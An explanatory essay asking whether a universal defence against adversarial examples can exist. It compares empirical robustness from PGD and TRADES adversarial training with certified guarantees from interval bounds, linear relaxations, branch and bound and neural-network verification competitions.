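# Can there be a universal defence against adversarial examples? Measured robustness and formal guarantees

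## Adversarial examples and what a defence would have to promise

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although its true label has not changed. The usual setting is image classification, where a classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, computes a score for every label it knows ("panda", "gibbon") and predicts the label with the highest score. A small, well-chosen change to the numbers can give a wrong label the highest score while a person comparing the two pictures sees no difference. Text and speech models have the same problem. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) collect cases in which swapping words for synonyms flips a model's judgement of whether a passage is positive or negative, and in which adding a sound too faint to notice turns "What is the time?"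 into the transcript "Cancel my meeting".

A defence is any change to a model, its training or the handling of its inputs that is meant to stop adversarial examples from causing errors. Whether a universal defence is possible depends heavily on what the defence is required to achieve, and most of the field's terms exist to specify that requirement exactly.

### Where the problem came from

Adversarial examples predate deep learning; Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace them to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few words could get a spam email past a filter while leaving the message readable. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) developed a general method for such attacks in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013. Their attack follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input lowers the model's "malicious"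 score fastest, and stops at a fixed distance from the original. They tested it on detectors that count keywords to identify malicious PDF files. Adding five to ten keywords almost always got a malicious file past a linear detector, which only computes a weighted sum of the counts. They also made a linear classifier misclassify a handwritten 3 as a 7, using a digit from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images.

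The name dates from the same year. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a deep neural network give a wrong label of their choice, and called the altered images adversarial examples. They found a barely visible change of this kind for every sample they tried from MNIST and from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network labelled every altered picture in one ImageNet set "ostrich".

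They found that sensitivity to noise alone could not explain the models' errors. On MNIST, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 1, which made the digits hard for a person to read, left it at 51%. Adversarial examples made for one model also often fooled another, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. Across six MNIST models, the share that carried over ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair.

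Much of the later research uses a third benchmark, CIFAR-10, which consists of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, compared with 784 for an MNIST digit and 150,528 for an ImageNet picture at the usual resolution. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report an ordinary network that classifies 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly without an attack and none of them correctly under attack. They add that after a decade of work no network comes near the robustness of human vision.

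### What the attacker may change

No classifier can withstand an attacker with unlimited freedom, who could simply replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. Every claim about a defence must therefore specify a perturbation set, the set of changes an attacker is allowed to make to an input. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities as part of the defence itself, since without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. They add that if a defence is claimed to withstand changes up to a given size by a given measure, an adversarial example outside that limit may be worth knowing about but does not refute the claim.

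For images the usual perturbation set is a norm ball, which limits the size of the change. The limit is the radius ε (epsilon), and there are two common ways to measure size:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. With ε = 8/255, the usual setting for CIFAR-10, each value may move by at most 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files, and all 3,072 may move at once.
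- The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change: square every individual change, add the squares and take the root.

A guarantee for one of these two balls does not cover the other, because each contains changes that the other excludes. Moving every CIFAR-10 value by 8/255, which the ℓ∞ ball allows, gives a change of ℓ2 length 1.74. That is far outside an ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255 (about 0.14), a radius that Mangal and colleagues use to compare certified defences. But that ℓ2 ball lets an attacker change a single pixel value by 36/255, which the ℓ∞ ball forbids.

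Norm balls are a convenient way to define which changes to an image an attacker may make. They are justified because a small enough change cannot alter what a picture shows, so the right answer stays the same everywhere in the ball. Other tasks call for other sets of allowed changes. For example, adding something to a PDF file is easy, but removing something without corrupting the file is hard, so Biggio and colleagues let their attacker add keywords but not delete them.

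Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence except secrets that are easy to replace and impossible to extract, such as a cryptographic key. An attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack. They consider resistance only to attacks that predate the defence to be very weak evidence of robustness.

### A case that can be solved exactly

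In a linear model, many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 images by multiplying each of the 3,072 input values by a weight, summing the products and adding a constant. A positive score means "cat". Let every weight be either 0.02 or −0.02, with some of each, and let the attacker change each input value by up to 8/255.

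To push the score down, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. All 3,072 changes now pull the same way, and the score falls by

3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 1.93.

If the attacker picks the direction of each change by tossing a coin, most of the effects cancel. The typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of values:

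√3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 0.035.

Each pixel value moves the same distance in both cases, but the effect on the score differs by a factor of 55. For an input the size of an ImageNet picture, again with equal weights, the factor would be 388. This is why random testing is a poor measure of what an attacker can do, and why high-dimensional inputs are vulnerable.

An ℓ∞ attacker with radius ε can move a linear score by at most ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|), where w₁, …, wₙ are the weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) centred their account of adversarial examples on this rule in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They tested it on a linear classifier that told MNIST 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised the error rate to 99%, though people can still read such digits easily.

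For a linear model the same sum serves as an attack and as a proof. Take a cat picture with a score of 2.50. The worst permitted change leaves it at 0.57, still "cat", so no change in the ball can succeed. A cat picture with a score of 1.50 ends at −0.43, and the attacker has an adversarial example in hand. Every image falls on one side or the other, and a few lines of arithmetic settle which. (Pixel values cannot go below 0 or above 1, which trims some of the changes, but the arithmetic can allow for that as well.)

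Deep networks lack this convenience. Many are piecewise linear, which means they act like one linear model within a small region of inputs and like another in the next region. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that these regions were large enough for the linear account to still apply. Their one-step attack, which moves every pixel by ε in the direction given by the gradient's sign, fooled a deep MNIST network on 89.4% of the altered digits. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly and found that it did not hold. The original and attacked images lay in different linear regions, and the network was less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. Although the attack works, the weights of the linear model at the original image therefore don't give the worst case over the whole ball.

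Finding the true worst case is NP-hard (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, 2026), so no known method is fast on every network. Even good approximations are hard to obtain (*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, 2024). In practice, researchers estimate the worst case from below with attacks and from above with proofs. An attack searches the ball and returns the most damaging change it finds, but there may be a worse one. A proof replaces the network's behaviour with a simpler overestimate of everything the attacker could achieve, which may include damage no real input can do. The two estimates match for a linear model, but usually differ for a deep network.

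### Measured, proved and true accuracy

This gap is why papers on robustness report several accuracies for the same model. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images and the perturbation set is fixed.

| Measure | Which images count | Example | Relation to true robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | those the model classifies correctly when nobody has altered them | 900 (90%) | cannot be lower |
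| Empirical robust accuracy | those it still classifies correctly after a given set of attacks | 650 (65%) | upper bound |
| True robust accuracy | those it classifies correctly under every permitted change | unknown | |
| Certified accuracy | those it classifies correctly and for which a certificate exists | 400 (40%) | lower bound |

A certificate is a proof that the model's prediction for one input does not change anywhere in the stated perturbation set. In the example, true robust accuracy lies somewhere between 40% and 65%. The 250 images in between have survived every attack so far, but nobody has proved them safe. Some may fall to an attack that no one has thought of, while others may be safe even though the available proof method cannot show it.

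Both ends of the bracket can move even when the model stays the same. If a new attack fools the model on 50 of the 650 surviving images, the upper end drops to 60%. If a sharper method of proof certifies 100 more images, the lower end rises to 50%. Mangal and colleagues point out that an empirical figure depends on the date of the test and the attacks then available, whereas a valid certificate stays valid.

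Jung and Szyller (2026) observe in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that a single adversarial example inside the certified region refutes a certificate. One such example does not refute an empirical accuracy of 65%, because the model already failed on 35% of the images.

A certificate establishes that the prediction stays constant, which is useful only if the right answer stays constant too. If the perturbation set is large enough to turn a 3 into a real 7, a certified "3" would be wrong for that 7. Some certificates are also statistical. The method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) uses random sampling and has a small chance of error, which the user sets in advance. Each percentage also describes only one test set. For 1,000 images drawn at random, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the figure for the whole population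 within about four percentage points of the measured one, with 95% confidence.

### What "universal" could mean

With these terms in place, "a universal defence" splits into at least three different promises.

The most modest promise covers every attack method within one perturbation set. The attacker may use any algorithm, provided the altered input stays in, for example, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, had this in mind when they called their methods "in a certain sense, universal". If a model's loss (the penalty for wrong or unsure answers) is low enough at every point of the set, no permitted attack works. They also considered one attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), a "universal" adversary among attacks that rely only on gradients. PGD takes repeated gradient steps to raise the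 loss and returns to the ball after each one. This second claim was a conjecture from experiments, and it doesn't cover attacks that do without gradients.

A much larger promise would cover every perturbation that leaves the true label unchanged, including rotations, shifts, changes of lighting and stickers on road signs. In the slides for their conference tutorial, *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter list several kinds of perturbation that one might allow, invite readers to add whatever else is needed, and call the choice "an important question (that we put aside)". Such a promise is hard to define. Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can state formally which pictures mean the same thing to a person, and a proof needs a formal statement.

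"Universal" can also mean that one procedure protects every model on every task, from malware detection to speech recognition. The changes an attacker may make differ by task, so researchers would have to define a suitable perturbation set for each task before they could test such a procedure.

Researchers take four main positions on which of these promises are possible and which are worth making. Mądry and colleagues hold that robust optimisation, which chooses a model's parameters to minimise the worst loss over a perturbation set, gives a concrete guarantee against a whole class of attacks, and they wrote in 2017 that secure networks were "within reach". Mangal and colleagues represent those who accept only proofs, because a robustness figure based on attacks holds only until someone finds a better attack. A third position is that no universal defence can exist, because almost every point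 in a high-dimensional space lies close to an error; *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) describes a geometric argument of this kind for why adversarial examples are so common. The fourth is that small perturbations are the wrong target, since real attackers have no reason to stay inside a norm ball. Even Carlini and colleagues, including Mądry, who defend this model of the attacker as a useful exercise, call it "highly limited".

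## The case for robust optimisation

Before 2017, most papers on adversarial examples either proposed a particular defence or attacked somebody else's. Mądry and colleagues wanted to start from the guarantee. They expressed what a robust model must achieve as a quantity to make small, then looked for a training method that would do so. The guarantee itself takes a few lines of mathematics, but whether training can achieve it for a deep network is an empirical question, and most of their paper consists of experiments to answer it.

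### The objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ (the network's weights) that keep the average loss low on images x with labels y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker alter every image before the model classifies it:

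min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here L is the loss, S the perturbation set, δ the attacker's change, and E the average over all the images the model may be given. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed change that most increases the loss for a fixed network and a single image. The outer minimisation is training, which finds the parameters that make this maximum loss smallest on average. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of the tutorial by Mądry and Kolter, explains that the attacker moves second and knows the parameters because the maximum is inside the minimum. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote about them from 1939.

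A small value of ρ rules out successful attacks on most images. If the loss on an image is below ln 2, about 0.69, the model gives the right label more than half of the probability and so predicts it. If the worst loss over S is below 0.69, then no change in S can fool the model on that image, whichever algorithm the attacker uses. Since ρ is the average worst loss and losses cannot be negative, a ρ of 0.05 would mean that at most 0.05/0.69, or 7.2%, of images could have a worst loss of 0.69 or more. True robust accuracy would then be at least 92.8%.

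### How PGD training works

The inner problem looks hard to solve because the loss of a deep network has many local maxima inside the ball. Earlier researchers had mostly treated the loss as linear and taken one step of size ε. Tests that use only this attack can produce absurd results. Mądry and colleagues point to a 2015 paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same flat grey, which no classifier can label.

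PGD takes many small steps instead. Each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ),

where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, α is the step size and Π moves any point that has left the ball back to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ ball this means clipping each pixel value separately. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, inside a ball of radius 8. A pixel value of 100 may therefore end anywhere from 92 to 108. Suppose the random starting point puts it at 97 and the gradient is positive throughout. It then goes to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107, reaches 109, which Π cuts to 108, and stays there. In a real attack the sign can change on the way, because each step uses a fresh gradient, and this is what lets PGD follow a curved loss where the one-step attack goes straight on.

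Training puts this attack inside the usual loop:

1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. Run PGD on each image against the network as it currently stands, from a random point in the ball.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, using the altered images and their original labels.
4. Move the parameters a small step against that gradient, and go back to the start.

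Each update changes the network, and the next attack targets the new version, so the adversarial examples change throughout training. With seven attack steps, each update requires eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

### Danskin's theorem

Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed and differentiates the loss at that one point. This relies on an unstated assumption, because the goal is to reduce the worst loss, and the worst perturbation changes as the parameters change.

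The justification is a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. It concerns the function φ(θ) = max_δ g(θ, δ). If g has a gradient in θ that varies continuously, and exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then the gradient of φ is the gradient of g in θ at δ*. Intuitively, after a small enough change in the parameters, the worst perturbations are still near δ*, so φ changes by nearly the same amount as g does at δ*.

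Neither condition holds for the networks in question. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope jumps at zero. The max-pooling units in these networks, which keep the largest of several neighbouring values, have similar kinks. PGD finds local maxima and cannot certify that any of them is the global one. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks occupy a set of measure zero, so training should never land exactly on one. They also argue that any local maximum is the worst point in some subset S′ of S, so the theorem gives a step that helps against an attacker confined to S′. That step may not reduce the worst loss over all of S, because the worst point may lie outside S′. Their remaining evidence is experimental, with the loss on freshly attacked training images falling steadily during training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

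The argument also contains a mistake that took some years to find. Mądry and colleagues had derived a corollary that a step against the gradient at any exact worst perturbation reduces the worst loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample. Cevher's lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, work through it with a single parameter θ, a perturbation δ between −1 and 1, and a loss of θδ. The worst loss is then |θ|, and at θ = 0 every δ is equally bad. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1, the update makes θ negative, and the worst loss rises from zero however short the step.

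In that example θ = 0 was already the best choice, so no step could have helped. But the same failure can occur where improvement is possible. Suppose perturbations A and B cause equal loss in a model with two parameters. The loss under A has gradient (2, 1) and the loss under B has gradient (−2, 1). A gradient descent step of size η on the loss under A alone lowers that loss by 5η but raises the loss under B by 3η, so the worst loss rises. Reducing only the second parameter would have lowered both losses. The original proof shows that a step along the gradient raises the worst loss, then relies on the inference that a step the other way must lower it. That inference is invalid where two perturbations tie.

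Near-ties are common. Cevher reports that PGD runs from different starting points end at clearly different perturbations with similar losses. Mądry and colleagues had found the same in 2017 and saw it as a point in their method's favour. With a near-tie, a tiny step still helps, but a step of practical length may not. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the right direction depends on all the worst perturbations together. Latorre and colleagues built a training method that approximates this direction. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with it gained robustness faster in the early stages than those trained with PGD. But plain PGD training did better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation (a standard rescaling of values between layers), and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why.

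The flaw is therefore in the theory, and the method still works. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) takes the usual practical view that the theorem does not strictly apply but the training gives good empirical robustness anyway. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) is more cautious, because practitioners generally stop the attack after a few steps, and a poor solution to the inner problem can make the parameter update misleading.

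Proofs that such training converges exist for much simpler cases. Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, prove convergence for two-layer networks on linearly separable data by changing the loss that the attack maximises. Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019), in *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning*, assume a loss that is convex in the parameters and strictly concave in the perturbation, and acknowledge that deep networks violate both assumptions. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, describe a simple setting with a linear classifier in which attacker and defender, each replying in turn with their best move, may never converge, even though a robust equilibrium exists.

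### What the experiments found

Mądry and colleagues' most surprising evidence concerns the inner problem. They took five test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for each image ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and were far lower on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones. The maxima were about as far apart as one would expect two random points in the ball to be, and the angles between them were near 90°. An attacker therefore has many different ways to damage the model, nearly all equally effective. If that holds generally, it hardly matters which one PGD finds.

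Ten images are a small sample, and 100,000 starting points are few for a ball in 3,072 dimensions. The paper acknowledges that the experiment does not rule out "isolated maxima with much larger function value" and argues only that gradient methods would have trouble finding them.

The network must also be able to represent a robust solution. A straight line may separate two groups of points but still cut through the small boxes around them, and a boundary that avoids all the boxes has to bend much more. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST by starting with a very small network, with two convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters, and repeatedly doubling its size. Small networks could learn to classify ordinary digits well, but when trained against PGD they predicted the same class for every input. Larger networks did learn under PGD training, and the value of the objective fell as network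 size increased.

On CIFAR-10, the benefit of a larger network was less clear. Making the layers ten times wider raised the clean accuracy of a PGD-trained network from 79.4% to 87.3%, but raised its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

The table gives the main results for the larger networks.

| Test | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.8% | 87.3% |
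| One gradient step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| Strongest PGD attack tried | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD examples made on an independently trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

With ordinary training, the same wide CIFAR-10 network had 95.2% clean accuracy and 3.5% accuracy under the 20-step attack. PGD training therefore lowered clean accuracy by about 8 points and raised empirical robust accuracy by about 42 points, a large improvement for its time.

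On MNIST, however, running the attack for longer and from more starting points reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%. The maxima may have similar losses, but for digits close to the decision boundary, small differences in loss determine whether the attack succeeds. Nothing in the experiment shows that the larger search found all the errors.

MNIST may also be an unusually favourable case. The first layer of Mądry and colleagues' robust network used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. The layer had become a set of thresholds, which ignore any change to a dark pixel that does not lift it past the cut-off. This suits digits because their pixels are mostly close to black or white, which is not true of colour photographs. But the thresholds alone do not explain the network's robustness, because when Mądry and colleagues built these features into a network by hand, without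 adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

They concluded hopefully that adversarially robust models "may be within current reach", which is a little more careful than the "within reach" of the paper's introduction. They called the robustness on CIFAR-10 significant but "still far from satisfactory", and expected larger networks to improve it. They also published the code for both models and invited other researchers to attack them.

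### The universal first-order adversary

Because the maxima cluster, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is a universal adversary among attacks that rely only on gradients. These attacks are called first-order because the gradient is the first derivative. If the conjecture is true, a network that resists PGD resists every first-order attack, including those not yet invented. In 2017, practically all the attacks in use were first-order.

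Mądry and colleagues compare this with cryptography. A modern cipher has to withstand an attacker who can do only a polynomial amount of computation, meaning an amount that grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. It does not have to withstand an attacker with unlimited computing power, who could try every key. Mądry and colleagues limit their attacker by method instead of running time, for practical reasons. Little was known about how computationally hard many machine-learning problems are, and nearly everyone in the field solved them with first-order methods.

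The analogy explains why a guarantee against a limited attacker can be worth having, but it is weaker support for this particular guarantee. A cryptographer's limit covers every algorithm that runs fast enough, including unforeseen kinds, and a security proof typically shows that breaking the scheme would also solve a problem that many people have tried and failed to solve. The conjecture about PGD has no such proof, and it does not cover an attacker who combines gradients with something else. Attackers with less information than PGD seem to be the smaller worry, because examples made on a copy of the network did less damage than direct attacks on both datasets.

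### TRADES

Two years later Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced TRADES, the main variant of PGD training, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. TRADES is based on splitting robust error into two parts. Natural error is the share of images the model misclassifies without an attack, and boundary error is the share it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, natural error was 12.7% and robust error was at least 54.2%, so boundary error was at least 41.5%.

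TRADES gives each part its own term:

min over f of E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ in the ball of L(f(x), f(x′)) ].

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second compares the model's output f(x) on that image with its output f(x′) on an altered one. During training, the attacker tries to move the prediction away from the model's original output, whereas Mądry and colleagues' attacker tries to move it away from the correct label. A common measure of the difference is KL divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities agree and grows as they diverge (*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, 2020). At x, the difference is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero and PGD would never move. The attack therefore starts with a little random noise. Because the second term doesn't use the label, unlabelled images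 can help to train the model.

The weight 1/λ sets how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. On CIFAR-10, with a mid-sized network, increasing 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 raised accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, at ε = 0.1, clean accuracy hardly changed.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the two methods on the type of wide network that Mądry and colleagues had used, with a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). Accuracy under attack was 47.0% for the original method and 56.6% for TRADES, and clean accuracy was 87.3% and 84.9%. With a smaller weight on its second term, TRADES did better than the original on both measures, with 49.1% under attack and 88.6% clean accuracy. Raising the attack from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered the accuracy of the most robust version by only another 0.2 points. TRADES also won a 2018 competition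 with about 2,000 submissions, where attackers could see only the predicted labels. On average, attackers needed changes 11.4% larger to fool TRADES than to fool the runner-up.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-part objective of this kind gives an upper bound on the robust error for problems with two classes, and that no tighter bound holds for every data distribution. The bound requires the true maximum of the second term, which they approximate with PGD in practice. They also extend the method to more than two classes, and they call both the approximation and the extension heuristics. TRADES improves on the 2017 results but adds no provable guarantees about the trained network.

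### The guarantee and the trained network

Some of the gap between the objective and the trained network comes from the loss. Attackers want to cause errors, but PGD maximises cross-entropy instead, and Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this substitution "voids all guarantees". Their example compares two outputs that an attacker could cause. With ten classes, suppose the first output gives the right label a probability of 0.11 and every other label 0.10 or slightly less. The prediction is still correct, but the loss is 2.21. If the second gives the right label 0.49 and one wrong label 0.51, the prediction is wrong even though the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first output and misses the error.

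The objection does not apply when the exact worst loss is below 0.69, because there is then no error for the attacker to miss. It matters when the worst loss is higher, as it was for more than half of the CIFAR-10 test images. Robey and colleagues therefore had the attacker maximise the lead of each wrong label over the right one and keep the largest lead found. Training against this attacker gave robustness comparable to that of standard adversarial training, so the choice of loss does not seem to be what limits robustness. Similarly, in Mądry and colleagues' tests, an attack that compared scores in a similar way left 46.8% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly classified, against 45.8% for ordinary PGD.

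The larger problem would remain whatever loss was used. An attack may not find the worst-case perturbation, so PGD training minimises only a lower bound on ρ, which can be close to zero while ρ itself is large.

In an extreme case, Mądry and colleagues trained the wide CIFAR-10 network on examples from the one-step attack. The network then correctly classified 90.3% of unaltered test images, 95.1% under the one-step attack and 0.0% under PGD. The one-step attack produces such a narrow range of changes that the network had learned to recognise them. The inner problem therefore looked solved when judged by the attack used in training, but almost any proper search of the ball found an error.

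PGD is a far better search, and its results changed much less when the testers searched harder. But inferring that a network is robust from its low training loss has the same flaw. The tutorial chapter warns that a network easily learns to do well against the particular attack it trains on, and asks what would happen if someone found a much better way to search the ball. In the chapter's MNIST experiment, training at ε = 0.1 cut the error under PGD from 71% to 2.8%, and longer attacks and random starts barely raised that figure. The loss around a test image was nearly flat in the two directions that the chapter plots, but the chapter notes that it could still rise steeply in another direction.

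The guarantee that no allowed attack will succeed therefore applies to the ideal objective, which uses the exact maximum loss, but not to a network trained with PGD. Extending the guarantee to the network requires an upper bound on its worst-case loss. The chapter describes training on such a bound as the other way to approach the same objective, and reports that it gives lower accuracy, both on unaltered images and under the best available attacks.

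## The case for accepting only proofs

A failed attack does not show that a network is robust, because no attack can search the whole perturbation set. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, each of an image's 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels, so the set around one image holds up to 17^3,072 images, a number with 3,780 digits. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* recounts that by 2019 stronger attacks had broken many of the defences that had first looked robust.

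Researchers who accept only proofs conclude that an image should count as safe only if it has a certificate. A certification method must be sound, meaning it never certifies a prediction that a permitted change could alter. Given enough time, an exact method also settles every case by finding either a proof or an adversarial example. Conservative methods are much faster but may fail to certify a robust prediction, and a lot of research goes into making this happen less often.

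### Interval bounds

The simplest method works out, layer by layer, the range of values each unit in the network can take. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it combines the lowest value of every input with a positive weight and the highest value of every input with a negative weight. It does the reverse to find the highest value. A ReLU unit then replaces any negative end of the range with zero. If the ranges at the last layer guarantee that the right label's score stays above all the others, the image has a certificate. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

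A tiny network shows where the method loses precision. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two ReLU units, one computing x₁ − x₂ and the other x₁ + x₂. The output is the first unit minus the second, plus 0.3, and a positive output means "cat". Take the input (1, 0) and let an attacker change each number by up to 0.1. Both sums then stay between 0.8 and 1.2, so the ReLUs have no effect and the output is

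(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) + 0.3 = 0.3 − 2x₂.

Since x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the output lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The prediction is always "cat", so the network is robust at this input.

The interval method uses only the two ranges. It gets a lowest output of 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.3 = −0.1 and a highest of 1.2 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.7. Because this range includes negative numbers, the method cannot certify the input. But an output of −0.1 is impossible, because the first unit would have to be 0.8, which requires x₁ = 0.9, while the second is 1.2, which requires x₁ = 1.1. In a deep network, every layer adds this kind of error, and the ranges can soon become too wide to be useful. One remedy is certified training, which trains the network to keep the ranges narrow.

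### Linear relaxations and branch and bound

A more precise method bounds each unit with linear functions of the inputs, which preserves the connection between units. In the example, the units equal x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ exactly. Substituting these expressions gives 0.3 − 2x₂, which has the correct minimum of 0.1, so the method certifies the input.

Units whose input can be either negative or positive are harder, because the ReLU bends at zero and no single linear function matches it. Suppose the unit's input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above. A linear relaxation traps the output between two straight lines:

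αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where the method may choose any α from 0 to 1.

Suppose the network's input is now (0.15, 0), so that both sums range from −0.05 to 0.35. The true minimum of the output is still 0.1, while intervals give a lower bound of −0.05. The relaxation bounds the second unit from above by 0.875(x₁ + x₂) + 0.044 and, with α = 0.875, the first from below by 0.875(x₁ − x₂). The output is therefore at least 0.256 − 1.75x₂, which is never below 0.081. This bound is slightly below the true minimum, but it is positive, which is enough for a certificate.

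If the network's constant were 0.21 instead of 0.3, the true minimum would be 0.01 and the relaxation would give −0.009. The network would be robust but unproved. Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem into cases:

- If x₁ + x₂ is negative, the second unit outputs zero, so the network's output is at least 0.21.
- If x₁ + x₂ is zero or positive, the second unit equals x₁ + x₂. The first unit is never less than x₁ − x₂, so the output is at least 0.21 − 2x₂, and therefore at least 0.01.

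The output is positive in both cases, which completes the proof. A solver repeats this process, splitting any case it cannot settle, until it has proved every case or found an adversarial example. The difficulty is that the number of cases can double with each undecided unit, so thirty such units can produce more than a billion cases.

### What exact verification costs

In 2017 Katz and colleagues, who introduced the solver Reluplex, proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. An adversarial example is easy to check by running the network on it. But finding one can be as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has a form such as "A or B or not C".

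*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that turns 3-SAT problems into networks, using building blocks from Katz and colleagues' paper. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The condition "A or B or not C" fails only if A = 0, B = 0 and C = 1. A single ReLU unit that computes max(0, C − A − B) outputs 1 in that case and 0 for every other true/false assignment. The benchmark rules out inputs strictly between 0 and 1, which two further units per variable can detect. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly, and through it every problem in NP.

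That result concerns the worst case, and networks that people use may be easier. In the 2026 competition, 13 solvers attempted 3,373 time-limited tasks in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxations with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 tasks, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on six of the 24 benchmarks.

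| Benchmark | Networks | Tasks settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each | 186 of 186 |
| SAT ReLU | 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables | 100 of 100 |
| VGG-16 | an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | two image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | two small transformers for CIFAR-10, at ε = 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
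| Certified training | six image classifiers, mostly difficult cases | 38 of 60 |

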